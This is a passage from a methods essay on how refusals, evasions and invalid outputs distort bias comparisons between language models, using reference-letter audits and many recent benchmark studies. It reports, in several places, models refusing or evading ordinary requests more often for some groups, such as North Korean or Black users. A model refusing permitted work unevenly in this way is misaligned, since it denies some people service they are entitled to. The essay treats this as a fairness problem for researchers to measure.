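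Only one person checked the refusals, so the study has no measure of agreement between readers. This probably matters little for short, explicit refusals. The choice of nationality is a more serious weakness, because a model may be cautious about helping North Koreans due to international sanctions rather than simple prejudice. Sanctions seem less likely to explain the difference on the opinion prompts, where the model only had to say how it would feel about a co-worker or neighbour. Repeating the study with nationalities not subject to sanctions would help settle the question.

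None of these limits affects the argument about scoring. Whatever caused Llama's refusals, the instruments gave a misleading picture of them.

### Partial refusals and evasions

Not every response is clearly a refusal or an answer. In the opinion set, some responses opened with a disclaimer, such as a statement that the writer is an AI, and then answered the question. Kashif and colleagues counted them separately and found that they were more common for Americans:

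| Model | Answers with a disclaimer, American | Answers with a disclaimer, North Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 18 of 40 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma 3 and Mistral | 10 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| All three | 28 of 160 | 8 of 137 |

Counting these disclaimers as refusals would have made the treatment of the two groups look more equal than it was. Llama would have had 38 refusals of American prompts and 50 of North Korean ones, a ratio of 1.32 instead of 2.15. Ignoring the disclaimers would hide that the other two models hedged more about Americans. It is therefore better to record them as a third category. A letter with a disclaimer still counts as valid, but a study can report how often each group gets one.

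The boundaries of this category are hard to draw. Khorramrouz and Levy counted a response as a partial refusal if it did what the prompt asked but added an ethical warning or disclaimer. Two people labelled 500 responses, and their agreement was 97% for full refusals but only 49% for partial ones. Al Hasan and Biswas similarly found that two AI judges agreed almost perfectly on which harmless prompts a model had refused, but often disagreed about whether a response to a harmful prompt was unsafe when it contained a disclaimer or gave only indirect help.

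Other responses evade the task without declining it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, had Gemma 3 12B complete about 2,200 sentence openings for each of several user profiles, including users who said they were Black, White or Singaporean. After accounting for prompt difficulty, they estimated that the model failed 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were White.

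Only 38 of the study's 1,743 failures were explicit refusals. The rest were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt when the model already had it. Users who said they were White received the most explicit refusals (15), while users who said they were Black received the most evasions (630). Counting only explicit refusals would have made it look as if White users got the worst service.

When the task is to write a letter, a reply that asks for unnecessary details is also an invalid artefact, and the manager has to send another message. Researchers should count these replies alongside refusals but label them separately, because a question can be useful when the request lacks information.

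### Three ways to treat refusals

Suppose a researcher asks a model to write 100 letters for women and 100 for men. The model refuses 50 of the requests for women and none of those for men. A judge finds biased wording in ten of the women's letters and ten of the men's.

| Treatment of refusals | Women | Men | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 10 of 50 letters biased (20%) | 10 of 100 letters biased (10%) | Bias is twice as common in women's letters |
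| Count them as unbiased | 10 of 100 outputs biased (10%) | 10 of 100 outputs biased (10%) | No difference |
| Report them separately | 50% refused; 20% of letters biased | None refused; 10% of letters biased | Women get fewer letters, and more of them are biased |

Dropping refusals is reasonable for a study of wording alone, if the result is checked using valid pairs or bounds. But it leaves out the 50 women who got no letter, and those refusals are probably the more serious problem here.

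Counting refusals as unbiased makes sense when declining is a correct answer. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) does this for BBQ, where refusing an ambiguous question has much the same effect as answering "unknown". The approach doesn't work for letters, since the model in the example looks fair only because it refused half of the women.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FairCoder*, build refusals into a fairness score for computer code. Models write functions that rate people such as job candidates, and the score is

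$$R + E - RE$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate and $E$ measures how evenly the remaining functions treat different groups, from 0 (always favouring one group) to 1 (completely even). A model that refuses every request gets a perfect 1. A model that refuses 90% of requests and always favours one group in the rest gets 0.9, the same as a model that never refuses and has an evenness of 0.9.

This is more sensible than it sounds, because "refusal" here includes any function that leaves out the sensitive attribute, such as a hiring function that ignores gender, which may be both complete and fair. A refused letter does not have that merit, so a study of letters should not use the formula.

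Reporting refusals as a separate outcome for each group avoids these problems. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, describe unequal refusal as a question of "access fairness" and propose that every evaluation include a standard summary called a Fairness Card. The card would state what counted as a refusal, whether refusals stayed in the scores, and how often the model refused each group. Kashif and colleagues also recommend reporting refusal rates by group alongside the bias found in completed responses.

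For reference letters, a researcher could report the content gap alongside the share of each group's requests that led to each of four outcomes: a letter without a disclaimer, a letter with one, a refusal or evasion, or another failure. If the model had a good reason to refuse some requests, such as a false claim about a medical licence, the researcher should report those requests separately.

The drawback is that the two results can rank models differently. One model might refuse women more often but write equally good letters for both sexes, while another never refuses but gives women weaker letters. Which model is fairer depends on how much worse it is to get no letter than a weak one, and the numbers alone can't determine that.

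## Rules for comparing models whose outputs differ in validity

Someone choosing between a model that often refuses to write letters for women and one that writes weaker letters for them needs a rule for handling refusals. Researchers have several, and two sensible rules can rank the same models in opposite orders.

Medical researchers face the same choice when patients die or stop treatment during a trial. Under FDA guidance on clinical trials, researchers should state what the trial is meant to find out and choose how to handle deaths and dropouts on that basis. ECRIN, a European clinical research network, lists five strategies from the guidance. One makes death part of the outcome, which is like scoring a missing letter as zero. Another compares only patients who would have an outcome under either treatment, which is like comparing only candidates who get a letter under either name.

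### What "comparably valid" can mean

In the loosest sense, two models have equal validity if their overall validity rates are the same. This ignores differences between groups. If half the requested letters are for men and half are for women, a model that writes 80% of the letters for each sex has the same overall rate as one that writes 95% of the men's and 65% of the women's.

A stricter meaning is that the models' validity rates match within each group, both for men's letters and for women's. The strictest is that the models produce valid letters for the same biographies under the same names.

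Equal rates within each group are not enough for a fair comparison of wording. Suppose 50 of 100 biographies are strong and 50 are thin, and that models P and Q write in exactly the same way. Women's letters score 0.02 less than men's for leadership when the biography is strong, and 0.10 less when it is thin. P fails on 20 thin biographies and Q on 20 strong ones, under both names. Both models are therefore 80% valid for men and 80% valid for women, but their measured penalties for women differ:

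$$\text{P: } \frac{50 \times 0.02 + 30 \times 0.10}{80} = 0.05 \qquad \text{Q: } \frac{30 \times 0.02 + 50 \times 0.10}{80} = 0.07$$

Model Q looks 40% more biased only because it wrote more letters from thin biographies. On the 60 biographies that both models completed, each model has a penalty of 0.06.

The same thing happens with other kinds of score. Wei, Xiang and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark *GraphInstruct* has models generate network graphs, point out that a model that gets the structure wrong can end up with the same total as one that ignores the instructions.

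A claim that models produce comparably valid outputs holds only for the task and the validity filter used. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), eight models gave valid answers 71.9% of the time when asked directly for an exchange rate between two outcomes, but 92.3% of the time on a qualitative version. The filter can affect one model much more than the others. When *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) applied broader rules for reading answers to all nine of its models, 2,179 answers previously marked invalid became valid, and 2,119 of them came from Mistral. Under the narrower rules, Mistral would have looked less reliable than it was.

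### Scoring only the valid letters

The complete-case comparison describes the letters that each model finished. It is a poor basis for ranking the models, because the letters a model is scored on depend on which ones it finished.

In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) faced this problem with four models on mathematics and science questions. They scored the answers in three ways: counting cut-off answers as wrong, using only the questions that each model had finished, and using only the questions that all four had finished. They warn that the second method overstates a model's accuracy, since the questions the model finishes tend to be the ones that are easy for it.

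A model that declines difficult questions can gain in the same way. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 models on the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Kimi K2.6 declined 14.7% of the questions. It got 61.8% of all questions right, well behind the 69.3% of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, but among the questions each model answered, Kimi was ahead by 72.4% to 69.9%. (With only about 137 questions, neither order is statistically secure.)

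Invalid outputs distort a comparison only slightly when they are rare. In Epstein's results, two unreadable replies from Claude Fable 5 accounted for the difference between 82.2% and 81.0%, which would not change the choice of model.

### Scoring only the letters that every model wrote

Restricting the comparison to items that are valid for every model solves the problem with P and Q. The comparison then uses the same biographies for every model, so differences in wording can't come from the mix of candidates. For letters, a biography stays in only if every model wrote a valid letter for it under both names.

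This can be very expensive. With five models there are ten letters per biography. If each is valid 80% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all ten are valid is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

A study that started with 1,000 biographies would have about 107 left. The cost depends heavily on the validity rate:

| Chance that each letter is valid | Two models (4 letters) | Five models (10 letters) | Ten models (20 letters) |
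|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.0% | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |

Real failures are rarely independent, so more items usually remain after filtering than independence would predict. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write 982,656 short summaries of résumés for hiring. Each résumé appeared under eight names that signalled different combinations of race and gender. A summary was valid if it had exactly four sentences and did not reveal the candidate's name. In each group, between 4.03% and 4.10% of summaries were invalid, so there was practically no validity gap. The researchers then kept only the sets in which all eight summaries were valid. If failures had been independent, about 72% of the summaries would have remained, but 94.5% did. A résumé that produced an invalid summary under one name evidently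 tended to do so under the others.

Few studies check their filter by group like this, and the result is convincing for comparisons between names. However, Nghiem and colleagues formed the sets separately for each model, so the models are compared on slightly different résumés, even though the names are compared on identical ones. Qwen broke the four-sentence rule most often, and one analysis has about 7% fewer pairs of summaries for Qwen than for GPT-4o-mini.

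One model that often fails to produce valid outputs can remove most of the questions from the shared set. In the study by Guedes de Souza and Panisson, only 71 of 198 graduate-level science questions were finished by all four models, even with the highest limit of 4,096 tokens. Qwen-3 32B was cut off on 59.7% of the questions, so it finished only about 80. The 71 shared questions are presumably easier than average, and a ranking based on them is weak evidence of how the models would rank on the other 127.

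A researcher can instead keep every item and drop the models with missing answers, but this can lose just as much data. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 50 models a large set of questionnaires, and more than 95% of the responses were usable. Yet keeping only the models that had answered every item left just two of the 50 for one questionnaire, on coping with stress.

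The rule also makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the study. Adding a weak model to a comparison of letters would remove biographies and could change the ranking of the other models, even though their letters stayed the same. *AusClinBench* had a milder version of this problem, because it originally left out questions that no model had answered correctly. When Epstein added 15 models, some of those questions returned to the benchmark, which partly explains why the scores of the ten earlier models moved by up to about 1.4 points.

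### Counting a failure as the worst outcome

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as wrong. This keeps the number of questions the same for every model and stops a model from improving its accuracy by skipping hard questions.

For letters, the equivalent measure is the probability that a candidate receives a strong letter from one request. A blank page, a refusal and a weak letter all count as failures. This is usually the most relevant number for the candidate, and it includes every candidate.

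Counting invalid outputs as wrong confuses writing ability with everything else that can prevent a usable output, including the researcher's own software. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested how compressing text affects models' accuracy, and counted an answer as wrong if a program could not find it in the output. In one condition, the program could read only 3.7% of Claude Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy appeared to rise by five percentage points when the text was more compressed, mainly because the program could read more of the answers. The study therefore reports no such gains where fewer than 95% of the original answers were readable.

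The rule can also contain an unstated judgement about how bad a failure is. A blank page that makes the manager click once more may be less harmful than a lukewarm letter that reaches the employer. If the study measures only whether the candidate got a strong letter, both failures count the same.

Researchers can often check whether the choice of rule matters by scoring the data both ways. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) had models sort scanned documents into 16 categories using three different prompts, and counted unreadable answers as errors. Mistral 7B failed to give a readable category for 2,771 of 38,377 documents, while gpt-oss-20b failed on nine. The study then repeated every comparison between prompts without the affected documents. No difference changed sign, and none gained or lost statistical significance, so readers of that study don't need to decide which rule is right.

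### Requiring a minimum validity rate

Some studies include a model only if enough of its outputs are valid, which is a sensible way to decide whether a comparison is worth making. If a model writes a letter one time in ten, the wording of those letters reflects a small and probably unusual part of its behaviour.

There is no agreement on where to set the minimum:

- Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, studied which numbers models pick when asked for a random one, and required a probability of at least 10% that the model gives a valid number. For numbers up to 30, the instruction-tuned models that met this requirement ranged from 21% to nearly 100%.
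- *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) required readable answers in 80% of trials.
- *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), a study of difficult exam questions, required 95%. This kept 29 of 37 models. Because safety filters and technical faults had caused many of the gaps, the missing answers were not a random sample, and the study also ran an analysis with 36 models.

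A minimum validity rate of 10% is far too low for comparing letters between groups, since it would admit models whose valid letters have almost nothing in common. Even a model that is 95% valid overall can have a validity gap of ten percentage points between groups, so it is better to apply the minimum to each group than to the overall rate. If at least 95% of the letters for men and at least 95% of those for women are valid, the gap can't exceed five points, and at least 90% of pairs have two valid letters.

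The minimum should also apply to each task. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations, set a 5% failure limit in advance. Only 15 of its 61,459 responses were unreadable, but all 15 came from one small model on one ranking task, where the failure rate was 5.1%.

Excluding a model avoids a misleading score, but the exclusion is a finding that users need to know about. Epstein left out Qwen 3.8 27B because 67 of its 284 replies were empty, and a score based on the rest would have described a biased selection of questions. That is the right decision for an accuracy table, but someone considering the model for use in a clinic would still want to know that nearly a quarter of its replies were blank, and *AusClinBench* reports this. Users would also want to know about the model that the physician-choice audit dropped after its pilot.

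### Retrying, or allowing longer outputs

A researcher can try to prevent the failures. If a low token limit causes them, raising the limit is the best remedy, because it replaces missing letters with real ones and leaves fewer failures to handle under the other rules.

*The Copy Ceiling* shows how many missing answers a higher token limit can recover. It tested one model on 57 questions while changing the background material in the prompt. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, 36% to 50% of answers were missing, depending on the material. Only 20 questions had an answer in every condition, and none of the differences on those 20 was significant. The author then raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, with one retry at 8,192 if the answer was empty. Missing answers fell to 2% to 5%, and 51 questions had an answer in every condition. In this second run, any background material gave clearly better answers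 than none.

A generous token limit may add little to token use, since a model that finishes early doesn't use the rest. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased average use by only 2.9 tokens. The book recommends setting the limit from observed output lengths rather than copying it from an earlier study.

The same limit can still affect models unequally. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) allowed eight models 32,768 tokens each. On problems from a difficult mathematics competition, the four reasoning models were cut off 6.8% to 11.4% of the time, and the other four 0.3% to 6.8%.

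Raising the token limit does not always let a model finish. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tested a reasoning model on 50 mathematics problems. The model ran out of tokens on 58% of them with a limit of 600, and on 22% with a limit of 4,096. It finished 22 of the problems in under 750 tokens, while 11 ran past 4,000, so it seems either to solve a problem quickly or to get stuck.

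Changing the limit can also change answers that were already complete. Guedes de Souza and Panisson tried seven limits between 64 and 4,096 tokens. Even after they excluded the answers that were cut off, the answers to between 3% and 19% of questions went from right to wrong at some higher limit, depending on the model and test. A longer letter may likewise differ in content from a short one, so the researcher should regenerate all the letters under the new limit instead of adding new letters to old ones.

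A comparison is fair only if every model and group gets the same number of tries. Some comparisons in *The Copy Ceiling* use answers collected under two different retry policies, and the paper does not attribute one of the resulting differences to any single cause.

### Reporting both gaps, and a case where the ranking reverses

The last option is to report the validity gap and the content gap side by side. One shows who gets a letter, and the other shows how the letters differ. Suppose two models produce these results, where a "strong" letter is one that scores above a threshold chosen in advance:

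| | Model A, men | Model A, women | Model B, men | Model B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that produce a valid letter | 95% | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| Valid letters that are strong | 56% | 50% | 52% | 50% |
| Chance of receiving a strong letter | 53.2% | 47.5% | 46.8% | 30.0% |

B looks fairer among valid letters, with a gap of two percentage points compared with A's six. But A is much fairer when we compare the chance of receiving a strong letter, because its gap is 5.7 points and B's is 16.8.

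The two results are connected. If $V$ is the validity rate and $q$ is the share of valid letters that are strong, the gap in the chance of a strong letter is

$$V_m q_m - V_w q_w = (V_m - V_w)\,\frac{q_m + q_w}{2} + \frac{V_m + V_w}{2}\,(q_m - q_w)$$

The first part of the gap comes from missing letters and the second from the quality of the letters that exist. For B, the parts are 15.3 and 1.5 points, so missing letters account for over 90% of the gap. For A, the parts are 0 and 5.7 points.

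B's two-point gap is also much less certain than A's six-point gap. B wrote valid letters for 90% of men and 60% of women, so a third of the men's letters may be for candidates who would not have got a valid letter as women. If every biography that produces a valid letter for a woman also produces one for a man, the bounds described earlier apply. Among candidates who would get a valid letter under either name, B's gap could be anywhere from 22 points in women's favour to 28 points in men's. Under the same assumption, A's gap stays at six points because its validity rates are equal and no letters need trimming. The complete-case comparison therefore doesn't establish that B's wording is fairer.

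Choosing between these two models is easy because men and women are both more likely to get a strong letter from A. The choice would be harder if A wrote fewer strong letters for everyone, because a company that needs one model would have to decide how much each gap matters.

### High validity does not guarantee a meaningful ranking

None of these rules would make much difference if all the models in a study nearly always produced valid outputs. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that the models could be ranked even then.

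One study gave ten leading models ten different tests of occupational gender bias, including multiple-choice questions, written descriptions of imaginary people, hiring decisions and reference letters. Of 8,040 responses, 96% to 98% were usable, and the rate for individual tests was between 80% and 100%. Two of the tests hardly distinguished between the models, which nearly always gave the neutral answer. The other eight detected bias.

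The researchers then checked whether those eight tests gave similar rankings of the models from most to least biased. They used Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.07, no better than chance ($p = 0.83$). For example, Mistral Large's scores were the furthest from neutral of any model on four tests, including the letters, and exactly neutral on two others, including the hiring decisions.

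The ranking included only nine models because it required a score on every test, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused every hiring question. Claude said it couldn't make such a decision from names alone, which is arguably the right response. But its exclusion also left out its usable scores on the other seven tests. Guey and colleagues recommend recording "declined" as a separate outcome.

Three models dropped out when the study was repeated with age instead of gender. GPT-5.2 and Claude would not choose between job candidates by age, and Gemini 3 Flash gave no usable answers on an opinion survey. Among the remaining seven models, the tests agreed more than chance would predict ($W = 0.32$, $p = 0.012$). This is weak evidence of a real ranking, because the agreement was no longer significant ($p = 0.14$) once the two tests that barely distinguished between models on age were left out. One of those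 tests was the opinion survey, so leaving it out also brought Gemini back into the comparison.

With nine models, the study could detect strong agreement between the tests but not weak agreement. Most of the tests were also short and unreliable. In the letter-based test, which used a word list, the models' ranking on half of the items did not predict their ranking on the other half. But noise can't easily explain the whole result. Guey and colleagues also ran six of the tests on six weaker models, which differed more in ability, and the rankings still did not agree. They attribute the disagreement to the tests measuring different things. Models tended to favour women when forced to choose between candidates but often defaulted to male stereotypes when writing freely.

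*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) shows how a comparison can go wrong with almost no missing data. Across 40,726 requests, only 0.4% of responses were still unreadable after one retry. Yet when the researchers reworded the instructions for rating job applications, Black applicants averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale and White applicants 3.43. This happened because a mistake in assigning names had given the Black names weaker applications on average. Once the researchers gave every application an equal share of names from each group, the averages were 3.23 for Black applicants and 3.17 for White applicants.

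This is the same distortion that made Q look more biased than P, but here no outputs were missing. A comparison of wording needs models that are valid on the same items, items that are balanced between the groups, and a score that measures the kind of bias the user cares about. The hiring and multiple-choice tests in the study by Guey and colleagues are weak evidence for someone choosing a model to write references, even if every answer is valid.

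### Don't users just ask again?

A practical objection is that judging validity on the first attempt is unrealistic, because a manager who gets a blank page will ask again, and one who gets a clumsy letter will edit it. On this view, model B's failure to produce some letters is a nuisance, and the wording of the letters it does produce is what matters.

This is a fair point for a person drafting one letter, and the effect of retries is easy to estimate. The estimates in the table hold if each attempt succeeds independently and the manager stops at the first valid letter.

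| Attempts allowed | Gap for A | Gap for B | Women who get a strong letter from A | Women who get a strong letter from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 points | 16.8 points | 47.5% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 6.0 points | 9.5 points | 49.9% | 42.0% |
| 3 | 6.0 points | 5.1 points | 50.0% | 46.8% |

With three attempts, B has the smaller gap, so the objection is right that the ranking can depend on how many times users try. Women are still slightly less likely to get a strong letter from B than from A, and getting any letter from B takes a woman 1.67 attempts on average and a man 1.11.

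The calculation also assumes that failures are random. If B always fails on the same 40% of women's biographies and the same 10% of men's, retrying doesn't help and the gap stays at 16.8 points. Guey and colleagues asked the models each of their 12 questions about age and hiring three times, and all 36 of Claude's answers were unusable. Their settings made answers nearly the same each time, so an ordinary user might have got a usable answer by retrying, but a model trained to refuse such questions will probably refuse again.

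Editing is less of a problem because the definition of a valid letter already allows for it. If managers would spend 15 minutes on a draft, the researcher can set the limit at 15 minutes instead of five. The researcher should still check whether women's letters need more of that time than men's.

In many systems, no person is present to ask the model again. Vohra and Ravikiran describe software that screens job applications, processes credit or directs patients, and passes on each decision without a person reading every case. A company might generate references or candidate summaries in the same way. The realistic number of attempts is then the number the software makes, which may be one.

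### A reporting procedure

There is no settled standard for comparing models whose outputs differ in validity. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a US government request for comments that closed in March 2026, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". For a comparison of reference letters, the following steps, taken in order, would cover the main risks.

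1. Write down the question, the definition of a valid letter and the main comparison rule before generating anything. Use the chance of a strong letter if the question is what candidates receive, and letters from the same biographies if it is how the models write.
2. Run a pilot with every model. Raise the token limit until longer outputs stop producing more valid letters, then fix the limit, the number of attempts and the minimum validity rate for each group.
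3. Send every model the same biographies under both names, several times each. Keep every output, including failed first attempts.
4. Apply one filter to all the models, and have people check a sample of accepted and rejected outputs from each model and group.
5. Report the first-attempt validity rate for each model and group, with the validity gap, its interval and the types of failure. Give refusals their own column, and list any excluded model with the reason.
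6. Next to these, report the content gap for each model on its valid pairs, with the number of pairs. Add bounds if the validity rates differ noticeably between groups.
7. Repeat the comparison using only the biographies that every model completed, and again with failures counted as the worst outcome. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, reports 48 versions of its analysis, but two or three are enough to show whether the order of the models depends on the rule.
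8. Rank the models only if the differences are larger than chance would produce and the order survives these checks. If it doesn't, report which model does better on each question and leave them unranked.
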